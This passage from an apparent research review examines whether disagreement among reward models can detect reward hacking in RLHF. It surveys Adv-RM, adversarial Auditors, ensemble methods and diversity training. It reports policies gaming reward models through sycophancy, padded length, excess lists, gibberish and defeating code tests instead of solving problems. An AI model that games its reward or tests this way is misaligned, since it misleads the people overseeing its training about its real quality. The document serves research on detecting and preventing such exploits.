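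Step 3 reduces the need for human labels by assuming that the adversarial output is the worse one, and this assumption is the method's weak point. The two members in the three-feature example differ only in their weight on length (0.5 and −0.5). If longer answers really are better, with a true weight of 0.5, an answer of quality 1 and length 10 is worth 6. The first member scores it 6 and the second −4, so it should pass the filter easily. Adv-RM would then record it as worse than an ordinary answer worth 1, whereas ReQueST would have asked a person to judge it.

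### How often the attack succeeds

The main test of the search used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward and two 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on its labels with different random seeds. An attack met the strict success criterion if the target scored the output above average and the gold reward scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On 128 training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded on 92.9 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for ordinary overoptimization, where a policy trained against the target for three times as long as was useful. On test prompts, the figures were 100 percent and 1.3 percent. Adv-RM had four attempts per prompt and submitted the one with the largest weighted gap, but an older kind of attack, replacing words with synonyms, had many more attempts and never met the strict criterion.

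The search's success depended heavily on the details of the reward. In an ablation, the strict success rate dropped to 73.3 percent without the filter, 16.4 percent without the unequal weights and zero without the score threshold. Disagreement was a poor guide to bad outputs until the researchers specified in the reward which model should be wrong.

They also attacked three large public reward models, using a different reward model as the second one each time. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which human judges preferred the output that the target scored lower.

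| Target | Ordinary overoptimization | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 23.6 | 83.0 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 17.7 | 78.9 |

Each target had its own weakness, usually an oddity of form that a human reader would spot at once. Exploits of one model worked weakly or not at all on another. This is expected because the search rewards outputs that the second model scores low, and so finds errors peculiar to the target. The paper notes that the search may therefore miss a bad output that every reward model rates highly. If the automatically labeled training pairs had the same error rate that human judges found in the attacks on the two Nemotron models, about a fifth of them would carry a wrong or doubtful label.

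### What the −0.70 correlation measures

The paper first defines disagreement as the standard deviation of the reward models' scores, then reuses the same symbol for $R_1 - \lambda R_2$. After this change, it reports correlations with the gold reward of −0.05 on ordinary outputs and −0.70 on adversarial ones for this experiment. These correlations therefore appear to be for $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, not for disagreement as usually defined.

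With $\lambda$ near 10, this quantity is mostly the second model's score with its sign reversed. Suppose each model's scores correlate with the gold reward at $c$, and with each other at $\rho$. The weighted gap then correlates with the gold reward at

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,c}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2-2\lambda\rho}},$$

which for $\lambda = 10$ and $\rho = 0.8$ is about $-0.98c$. A figure of −0.05 would mean that the second model could hardly tell good ordinary outputs from bad ones, a surprising result for a model trained on the gold reward's own labels. Pooling scores from different prompts could explain some of it, because of the free constant in each prompt's scores. The figure would also make sense if the measurement in fact used equal weights, since at $\lambda = 1$ the formula gives zero however accurate the models are. Either way, −0.05 is poor evidence that the standard deviation of an ensemble's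 scores says nothing about ordinary outputs.

The −0.70 is easier to interpret. The target gave similar scores to adversarial and ordinary outputs, so the second model probably accounts for most of the variation in the gap. When the second model gave a low score to an output that the target scored highly, the gold reward tended to be low too. This is good evidence that one reward model can detect outputs that exploit another, even when the two differ only in their random seed. It doesn't show that a large spread in scores among ensemble members, with none singled out as the target, would predict quality equally well.

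Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, tested the plain variance among five models' predictions. Each model estimates the probability that the first of two responses is better, and a larger language model supplied the true preferences. On the tenth of held-out comparisons with the lowest variance, the ensemble was right 92.0 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent on the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen error had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67 percent of the time, so ordinary disagreement carries some information about errors.

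They then trained two policies against each other. One answers a prompt in a way that keeps the variance low, and the other sees that answer and writes an alternative that makes the variance high. They called a comparison disputed if its variance was high enough to rank in the top tenth of comparisons from the untrained policies.

| Share of comparisons (percent) | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
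|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Disputed and wrongly ranked | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Wrongly ranked | 34.3 | 19.4 |

The search more than doubled the number of errors that disagreement could flag, while the total number of errors fell. The reward models disagreed on about half of the trained policies' errors, up from about 13 percent for the untrained policies. This would help a developer with a small labeling budget, because disputed errors are the ones an ensemble can select for a person to check. But searching for disagreement is different from searching for errors. Formenti and colleagues did not test whether retraining on the comparisons makes the models more robust.

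### Retraining and its cost

Adv-RM does include that test. When reward models trained on human preferences also went through adversarial training, RLHF kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps. In the gold-reward experiment, adversarial training raised the policy's best score only a little, and its main benefit was that the score did not fall afterwards. Adv-RM matched or beat the alternatives in that experiment, including an ensemble's mean and that mean minus the ensemble's standard deviation.

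Two rounds worked best, and the attack no longer succeeded afterward. About 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best final policy, and adding more made it worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfits to the adversarial outputs because they are too alike. A single policy trained to maximize one reward tends to settle on a few successful patterns, which limits a method meant to anticipate many different exploits.

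Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 192 for the adversarial policy and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. The additional 448 GPU hours would be enough to train 14 more reward models of the same size, and it would be useful to know whether a larger ensemble could provide the same stability.

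### Would ordinary training find the same exploits?

An ordinary policy probably finds few outputs that meet the strict criterion. When overoptimized against the target, it often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, and these rarely qualified. The adversarial policy produced far stranger text, but training on that text still stabilized ordinary RLHF.

One explanation is that ordinary training would eventually reach similar outputs, and adversarial training corrects the reward model's scores for them in advance. Another is that the new reward model may give lower scores to unusual text in general, because every adversarial pair ranks an output typical of the starting model above an unusual one. Results from a simpler method, RRM, fit this second explanation. RRM adds comparisons with responses taken at random from other prompts. These responses had a success rate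 of zero as attacks, but RRM was still a strong baseline in the RLHF runs. Adv-RM was clearly more stable than RRM, however, so the choice of outputs seems to matter too.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, give further reason to think that both effects exist. They trained reward models against several artificial manipulations of text and tested each model on the manipulations it had not been trained against. The table gives the percentage success rates of two of these attacks. One replaces tokens in a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one, and the other inserts an irrelevant sentence into the preferred answer to raise its score.

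| Training | Replaced tokens | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 2.33 |
| Against replaced tokens | 68.3 | 2.04 |
| Against inserted sentences | 92.0 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 64.7 | 0.03 |

Training against one manipulation did little to protect against the other. If the same is true of exploits that policies find, an adversarial search will protect mainly against exploits resembling its own. Yet the combined training also helped in RLHF, where no one was deliberately replacing tokens or inserting sentences. In one comparison, a language model judge preferred the resulting policy's answers 46.1 percent of the time and the ordinary policy's 39.9 percent, with the rest tied. The policies also stayed closer to their starting point. A reward model can therefore become harder to exploit without having seen the exploits a policy would have found. Tamber and colleagues point out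 that the Adv-RM experiments did not test the retrained models against standard attacks like these, so how far Adv-RM's protection extends is unknown.

The exploits a search finds also depend on which outputs it explores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to readable text and found nonsense that leading reward models score above good reference answers, although random text scores poorly. A policy that starts from fluent language and is trained with a KL penalty may never produce such text. Formenti and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they kept the answering policy fixed and trained only its adversary. On a benchmark of checkable instructions, that adversary satisfied every requirement in 28.3 percent of prompts, compared with 35.1 percent for one trained against a changing opponent. An adversary with a fixed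 opponent can apparently increase disagreement by neglecting the task, which makes its outputs less like those of a policy trained to be useful.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a policy against an unprotected reward model until it overoptimizes, collect its exploits, and count how many the adversarially trained model penalizes. A control model, trained on the same number of unusual but harmless outputs, would show how much of that effect comes from a general tendency to penalize unusual outputs.

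### Searching without a second reward model

An adversarial search does not have to use disagreement. PET trains on whatever its single reward model ranks first. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to steer text generation token by token. To find bad answers with high scores, it starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences and favors likely next tokens that raise the score. To find good answers with low scores, it starts from a well-trained policy and favors likely next tokens that lower the score. The starting policy determines whether an answer is labeled good or bad, so the method does not depend on a second model being right. Unlike Adv-RM, the method also searches for underrated answers. These matter because a conservative reward model will tend to underrate good answers that are unfamiliar.

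*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second reward model with a detector. An adversarial policy, the Hacker, is trained to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network, the Auditor, takes the activations from that model's last layer before the score and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor gives its answer a low $A$, and the Auditor continues to train on the Hacker's recent and past outputs.

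Not every high-scoring Hacker output is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to pick examples. For each prompt, the difference between the activations for the preferred and the rejected answer gives a direction of improvement. An output counts as suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer without moving in that direction. Once the Auditor is trained, an ordinary policy learns from the reward

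$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its score, and one rated at 0.21 keeps 4 percent. (The scores have to be positive, since shrinking a negative score toward zero would raise it.)

The comparison below uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy is how often the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming is how often it defeats the tests instead of solving the problem.

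| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| PPO, one reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8 | 219 | 40.6 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker outputs | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

Retraining on the Hacker's outputs worked better than Adv-RM, which suggests that searching for disagreement is not the best way to find these particular exploits. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data. Using the Auditor during policy training improved results more than retraining did. This improvement did not come from making the policy overly cautious, since helpfulness in the sycophancy test was 78.6 with the Auditor, compared with 79.2 with plain PPO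 and 72.8 with Adv-RM.

On 500 good answers and 500 exploits with similarly high scores, the Auditor's ratings averaged 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. These results make a good case for looking inside the reward model, but Beigi and colleagues did not make the most relevant comparison, which is how well an ensemble's disagreement would separate the same answers.

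The Auditor also depends on the exploits its Hacker has found, much as Adv-RM depends on its adversarial policy. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or excessive length detected the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random good answer, so 0.5 is chance.) Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, so a developer worried about exploits in code would have to run the search on code.

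## Does disagreement carry over to inputs it was not trained on?

Beigi and colleagues' Auditor transferred poorly between exploits in conversation and in code. An ensemble trained to disagree on one set of outputs may also transfer poorly when the policy produces outputs unlike those in that set.

The four views first differ on this question. If building in disagreement beforehand is enough, ensemble members that disagree on a developer's unlabeled inputs have learned different rules for what makes an answer good, so they should also score exploits nobody collected differently. If built-in disagreement misses what the policy finds, the extra spread in their scores should appear on the inputs chosen for training and mostly disappear on others. The case for training on the policy's own outputs assumes that disagreement extends a little beyond those outputs but must be renewed as the policy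 changes. The case for adversarial search assumes that protection against the exploits the search found extends to those an ordinary policy will find.

### What the unlabeled inputs must contain

The most careful evidence on engineered disagreement comes from image classifiers. Benoit and colleagues varied the unlabeled inputs given to DivDis, which rewards independent predictions, and D-BAT, which rewards opposite ones.

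They began with points in a square whose coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from −1 to 1. The true rule puts a point in class 1 when $x_1 > 0$. All the labeled points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, where a false rule, $x_2 < 0$, gives the same answers. The first model learns the false rule, and the method then trains a second model to differ from it on the unlabeled points. (For this comparison they trained DivDis's models one after the other, as D-BAT does.)

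The result depends on the *spurious ratio*, the share of unlabeled points on which the true and false rules agree.

| Spurious ratio | Second model under D-BAT | Second model under DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True rule | Diagonal boundary, $x_1 > x_2$ |
| 0.5 | False rule reversed | True rule |

At a ratio of 0, the true rule contradicts the false one on every unlabeled point, which is what D-BAT rewards. At 0.5, the two rules agree on half the points, as independent rules would. On points spread evenly over the square, the diagonal rule is right 75 percent of the time. The reversed rule is right 50 percent of the time, no better than the false rule it reverses. Because the reversed rule also gets every labeled point wrong, D-BAT can learn it only if the penalty on agreement outweighs the loss on the labeled points.

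The pattern held for images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points when a method was used away from its best ratio. Changing the number of models or the weight on the diversity term did not recover the lost accuracy.

The choice of network mattered too. On the bird photographs and on pictures of office and household objects, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no combination was best on both datasets. Benoit and colleagues then built a case in which the network and the unlabeled inputs interact. They used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain neural network, and a ResNet, which is a standard network for images. Each tended to learn its own false rule first, and both rules fit the labels. One unlabeled set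 contradicted the MLP's false rule on every image and the ResNet's on half of them, and the other set did the reverse. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50.

| False rule contradicted on every image | MLP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The ResNet's | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT needs unlabeled inputs that contradict what the first model learned, so a set that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another.

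Adding models to the ensemble did not help. With the second-best network on the bird photographs, D-BAT's best model reached 57.1 percent accuracy on the worst group whether there were two models or five. DivDis fell from 49.4 percent to 48.4, and dropped further with many more heads, up to 64.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For $N$ new inputs and two classes, there is always a set of $2N-1$ labelings that agree with one another on at most half the inputs, while each is right on at most half. For example, if there are two new inputs whose correct labels are both 1, the labelings (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) meet both conditions. A flexible enough network could fit the labeled data perfectly and still produce any of them. The methods work in practice because networks tend to learn some rules rather than others, and the correct rule has to be among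 those they tend to learn.

### How much of this applies to reward models

The dependence on unlabeled inputs should carry over. For a reward model, the spurious ratio would be the share of unlabeled pairs in which the misleading trait and true quality favor the same output. A developer cannot compute it without labels showing which output is better.

The ratio would also change as the policy learns. Early on, an output that scores higher is usually better, so the ratio is near 1 and neither method can separate the trait from quality. When an exploit is paired with a better, ordinary output, the exploit ranks higher on the trait but lower on quality, so a set of such pairs has a ratio of 0. A ratio of 0 would suit D-BAT's loss better than DivDis's. These pairs are also a reason to use policy outputs, although the useful outputs arrive only when overoptimization has begun.

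The interaction between network and data probably carries over as well. Two developers with different base models may start from different shortcuts, and so need different unlabeled inputs.

The accuracy figures are harder to apply to reward models. Benoit and colleagues assumed that an oracle picks the best model at the end, so their figures measure whether any one model found the true rule. A pessimistic ensemble can work without such a model, because it needs only one member to score each exploit low, and it can be a different member each time. In the example with two inputs, the three labelings disagree on both inputs even though none of them is good. An ensemble could therefore fail their test and still give useful warnings. For the same reason, their finding that a third member adds nothing does not show that a third reward model would not help under a minimum rule.

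The fixed test sets favor the methods, however, because no policy chose the images.

### Reward models on an optimized policy's outputs

Experiments with language models do include an optimizing policy, but not engineered disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the random seeds. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five base models, and all 25 had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data.

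In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of $n$ summaries, and the other models scored its pick. These are the average scores for the largest models, which had 3 billion parameters.

| $n$ | The model that picked | Others on the same base | Others on different bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

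The gap widens with $n$ in proportion to the gain. At every $n$, the improvement measured by models on different bases is about 76 percent of that measured by the picking model, and for models on the same base it is about 89 percent. If two models' scores for ordinary outputs are jointly Gaussian, with equal spread and correlation $\rho$, then the improvement in the second model's score for the first model's pick is on average $\rho$ times the improvement in the first model's score. Fixed correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 would therefore produce the whole table. The mean squared difference between two such models is proportional to $1-\rho$, so it is roughly twice as large when their pretraining seeds differ.

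These results make a good case for varying the pretraining seed. They are weaker evidence that disagreement grows on unfamiliar outputs, because they could occur even if the models differed no more on selected summaries than on ordinary ones. Increasing model size also did not remove the disagreement. Models on different bases registered 80 percent of the improvement at the smallest size and 74 percent at the middle one.

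Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, and the reward models' rankings diverged over time. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this on five summaries per prompt, drawn from the policy every 2,000 training steps. The rank correlation between models fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower for models built on different base models. Part of the drop could be because an optimized policy may write five very similar summaries, which are hard to rank consistently. Even so, this is the best evidence that reward models can disagree on the policy's new outputs without being trained to disagree.

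The next table shows how that affected policies trained to summarize Reddit posts, measured by their average score from a larger reward model. Each ensemble had five members and used the mean of their scores.

| Size of reward models | KL penalty weight | Single model | Five on one base | Five on different bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
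| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, every policy got worse as the penalty weakened. At the middle size, the policy kept improving only with an ensemble whose members had different bases. At the largest size, an ensemble still helped a lot, but it no longer mattered whether its members shared a base. The contrast was largest on the dialogue task. With the smallest models and a penalty weight of 0.025, the policy scored −0.35 with a single reward model, 0.04 with an ensemble on one base and 1.22 with an ensemble on different bases. At a weight of 0.1, all three had scored between 1.4 and 1.5.

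Most of this benefit seems to come from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies on the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement directly. The reward models did disagree on the outputs the policy reached, but penalizing that disagreement brought no consistent gain. In the six ensemble runs on summaries with the weakest KL penalty, the result differed from the plain mean's by less than 0.2 each time, and was higher in three runs and lower in three.

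Reward hacking was more apparent when a language model that had not seen the preference data judged the outputs instead. The policy's win rates fell as it moved away from its starting point.

Some exploits persisted with every ensemble. In the preference data for dialogue, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After training on the ensemble's mean, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original post became about twice as long. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the ensemble members rewarded these habits. The case is less clear for lists, because only three of the five members produced a policy with as many lists when used alone. The other two might have scored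 lists lower, and the mean could have hidden that.

### Disagreement as a guide to what to label

A second body of work uses disagreement to decide which behavior a person should judge next. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that members disagree mostly about things the policy never does, which is a bad sign for carry-over.

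PEBBLE learns a reward from comparisons while a simulated robot trains. It can choose these comparisons, or queries, by disagreement among three reward networks. In a simple test, an agent had to move across a plane to a goal, and an overseer answered eight queries. The segments of behavior chosen for disagreement typically lay outside the region that the current policy visited. In three walking and running tasks, the current policy likewise gave low probability to the behavior in PEBBLE's queries. Restricting the queries to recent behavior, with no other change, raised that probability and clearly improved performance.

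The full method, QPA, drops the ensemble and picks queries at random from recent behavior, usually the last 10 trajectories. With 100 comparisons on a walking task, it reached a reward of 803, against 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for training on the true reward. The gap between QPA and PEBBLE overstates the effect of query selection, because QPA also changes how the policy reuses its experience and cuts each labeled segment into many shorter ones. In a separate test, drawing 20 or 50 percent of the queries from the full history made QPA worse.

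The reasoning behind recent queries is easy to state. If the learned reward is off by at most $\epsilon$ per step on average over the states a policy visits, and each later step counts for $\gamma$ times the one before, the policy's estimated total reward is off by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound covers only the current policy, so it leaves out reward errors on behavior that policy doesn't produce. But an exploit is by definition behavior that further optimization will push the policy toward. Recent queries can correct an overrated behavior once the policy has begun to show it, though each query needs a label.

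This work is about choosing which behavior to label. The same finding seems less of a problem when disagreement is used as a penalty. If members disagree strongly about behavior just outside what the policy does now, a query there may be wasted, but a penalty there keeps the policy from drifting toward it. Hu and colleagues did not apply such a penalty. They showed that disagreement was lower on the policy's own behavior than elsewhere, but not that it was low.

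Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, got a contrary result when all the behavior came from a fixed set of recordings. They chose queries from the recordings, fitted a reward to the answers, and trained a policy on the same recordings. Many standard tasks were useless for this test because a policy trained with a constant reward did about as well as one trained with the true reward. The table shows the five tasks on which a constant reward clearly hurt performance. A score of 100 matches training on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

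| Task | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

In the paper's results, queries chosen by ensemble disagreement beat random ones on four of the five tasks, although its discussion says all five. The averages cover only three seeds, so any single row is weak evidence. The last column measures disagreement as the variation in one network's answers when parts of it are switched off at random. Choosing queries this way did worse than random on four tasks, so the results depend on how the disagreement is produced as well as how it is used.

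The two results are compatible. Shin and colleagues drew their queries from the same recordings on which they later trained the policy, so a segment the reward models disagreed about was likely to be relevant to that training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the policy had often stopped behaving as it did in the queried segments. On this reading, disagreement is useful when the pool of inputs matches what the policy will do, and a language model's developer cannot arrange that match in advance.

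With language models, even a well-matched pool did not help. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons of summaries for labeling, taking the most disputed one from each random batch of 16. These were no more useful than randomly chosen comparisons, probably because disagreement was weakly linked to error. The rank correlation of 0.36 mentioned earlier required 42 members, and with 3 it was only 0.25. Gleave and Irving thought thousands of members might be enough.

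Gleave and Irving used existing summaries, and no policy optimized against their ensemble, so the correlation could be higher or lower on outputs that exploit the reward model. The much stronger correlation in the Adv-RM experiment doesn't show which, because a policy had searched for those outputs. Gleave and Irving add that newly written pairs might have been more informative than any in the pool.

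### Tests from 2026

*RewardUQ*, a recent comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, trained its models on three preference datasets and tested them on a separate benchmark, which checks whether the estimates hold up when the data changes. Gains tapered off as the models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the larger ones. The study left out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from other factors that affect a training run, so it did not test them on outputs found by an optimizing policy.

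Afrin and Shihab did include a short search. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, then used every possible panel drawn from five evaluators to pick one answer per problem. An exact check of the result determined whether each pick was correct. Going from one evaluator to five raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Choosing by the panel's mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems. Choosing by the minimum score or with an uncertainty penalty gave 10.8 percent, a difference of one problem. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7 percent. Only 3 percent of the language model's attempts were correct, so small effects are hard to detect in this setting. Still, the result fits the reinforcement learning runs of Eisenstein and colleagues, where averaging helped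 and taking disagreement into account added little.

### An experiment to separate the views

None of these studies trained ensemble members to differ on several kinds of output and then measured their disagreement on exploits found later. The test of the loop described earlier would compare the policies that different ensembles produce, so a companion experiment should measure the disagreement directly.

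It would start from one base model and one set of pairs labeled by a gold reward. The researchers would train four ensembles of five members with the same seeds. One would have no diversity term. The others would share a single diversity loss and differ only in where it acts:

- on the labeled outputs;
- on random outputs, sampled from the reference model for new prompts;
- on policy outputs, taken from a policy partway through ordinary training, say at a KL divergence of 10.

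The weight on the diversity term would need adjusting so that all the ensembles predict held-out labels about equally well. Otherwise a large spread might only mean that some members fit the labels badly.

With the ensembles frozen, new policies would look for exploits on new prompts. One group would optimize against a separate reward model that belongs to no ensemble, so that every ensemble is tested on the same exploits. This would show how far engineered disagreement carries over. A second group would optimize against each ensemble's own minimum score. The ensemble's disagreement has already failed to stop the exploits this group finds, and those are the ones a developer has to worry about. An ensemble could do well on the first group's exploits and badly on the second's. This would happen with the two members in the three-feature example if the first group's policies padded their answers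 and the second group's flattered the user.

The measure could be the AUC of disagreement in telling exploits from good outputs. The good outputs should match the exploits in score and in likelihood under the reference model. Without that match, an ensemble whose members disagree on everything unfamiliar would look like an excellent detector, but using it would also reject good unfamiliar answers. As in the loop, members' scores should be taken relative to a reference output.

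Researchers should collect exploits at several distances, such as KL divergences of 10, 30 and 100, because the views differ most on the effect of distance. If disagreement trained on random outputs detects exploits at 100 as well as disagreement trained on policy outputs does, the early approach is sufficient and much simpler. If the ensemble trained on policy outputs detects exploits better than the others at 10 but no longer does at 100, retraining is necessary. If all three match the ensemble with no diversity term, engineered disagreement does not carry over to inputs it was not trained on.

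Each condition needs several independent policies, since 1,000 exploits from a single run may amount to little more than one observation.

A fifth ensemble would show whether engineered disagreement can match the disagreement that comes from changing the pretraining seed. Its members would start from base models pretrained with different seeds and train without a diversity term. This would take little compute at small scale, because Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models.

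## Can disagreement reveal an error that every member shares?

Even if disagreement carried over perfectly to new outputs, it could not reveal an exploit that every member overrates by the same amount. This *shared error* is a problem for all four views, but especially for retraining on policy outputs, which is supposed to remove false agreement wherever the policy finds it.

### What averaging leaves behind

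Afrin and Shihab treat each member's score as the output's true quality $q$ plus an error. In the simplest version of their model, the error has a part $c$ that is the same for every member and a part $u_i$ that belongs to member $i$ alone:

$$r_i = q + c + u_i.$$

Averaging the scores of $k$ members divides the variance of the separate parts by $k$ and leaves the shared part, $c$, unchanged. Disagreement depends only on the separate parts, because subtracting the mean from each score cancels $c$.

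Let each member's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. With $\bar e$ for the error of the mean score,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho).$$

The *effective size* of an ensemble is the number of independent members whose mean would have the same error variance, which is $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. For four members with $\sigma^2 = 1$:

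| Error correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Average squared disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

If the members' errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of members cannot reduce the error variance below half that of a single member, which is the same reduction two independent members would give.

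In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy optimized against the mean of $n$ reward models approaches the performance of one optimized against the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem assumes that the members are independent draws from a training procedure whose average score for every output equals the true reward, which sets $c$ to zero. If the procedure's average were $q + c$, a larger ensemble would only lead the policy more reliably to the best outputs according to $q + c$. They leave such systematic bias to future work.

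### The same scores with different true values

In each row of the table, the middle two columns add up to $\sigma^2$, so a developer who knew $\sigma^2$ could subtract the disagreement to find the size of the mean's error. But $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference between scores and true quality, and the developer doesn't know true quality.

Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing else in the scores can reveal an error that every member shares. Adding any function $h$ of the outputs that averages zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, changes the shared error by $h$ but leaves every score the same. The mean, the disagreement and anything else computed from the scores therefore stay the same too.

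| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1's score | 2 | 7 |
| Member 2's score | 4 | 5 |
| Mean score | 3 | 6 |
| Disagreement | 1 | 1 |
| True quality, case 1 | 3 | 6 |
| True quality, case 2 | 5 | 4 |

B is the right choice in case 1, where the members' errors cancel, but the wrong choice in case 2, where the members together underrate A by 2 and overrate B by 2. Adding members or outputs would not help, because the same construction works for any number of them.

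Under the proof, a shared error could still be detected with evidence about quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors are structured. The audit by Afrin and Shihab included CARE, a method that makes such an assumption by modeling quality and shared influences as separate hidden factors. CARE picked a correct answer for 9.2 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 10.0 percent for the plain mean, a difference well within the noise.

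### How much a search can gain from it

When a search picks the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates, the winner's error is at most the largest of the $n$ errors. If the tails of the mean's error are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,v\,\log n},$$

apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount on average.

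With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 32 candidates, the limit on overstatement is 2.63 for one member. For four members with an error correlation of 0.5 it is 2.08, and for infinitely many such members it is 1.86. For four members with independent errors it is 1.32. Reducing the correlation can therefore lower the limit more than adding any number of members. These limits are fairly loose. In simulations with Gaussian errors, the actual overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of its limit, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12 percent.

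The guarantees also cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors remain equally well behaved conditional on the search's history. Afrin and Shihab exclude a policy and reward model that change together, as in the retraining loop, because that condition can then fail. Even with fixed members, a policy can move to outputs where the shared error is far larger than on the outputs used to estimate $v$. In the three-feature example, the shared error grows by 0.8 with every unit of flattery.

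### Measurements on real evaluators

Afrin and Shihab measured these quantities for four reward models from three model families, using another reward model as the standard of quality. The effective size was 1.56 on answers from one small language model and 1.49 on answers from a second. Compared with a single member, the four reduced the overstatement of the best of 32 answers by 33 and 46 percent, but reduced the shortfall in quality by only 10 and 16 percent. In their later audit with exact answers, going from one evaluator to five also clearly reduced overstatement but raised the rate of correct picks by only 2.8 percentage points.

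An effective size of about 1.5 may be too low, however, because noise in the standard of quality enters every member's estimated error at once and looks exactly like a shared error. In a simulation where the error of the members' mean had a true variance of 0.625, a standard with a noise variance of 1 produced an estimate of 1.63. Comparing the errors relative to two standards with independent noise gave an estimate of 0.62. But suitable pairs of standards are hard to find. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

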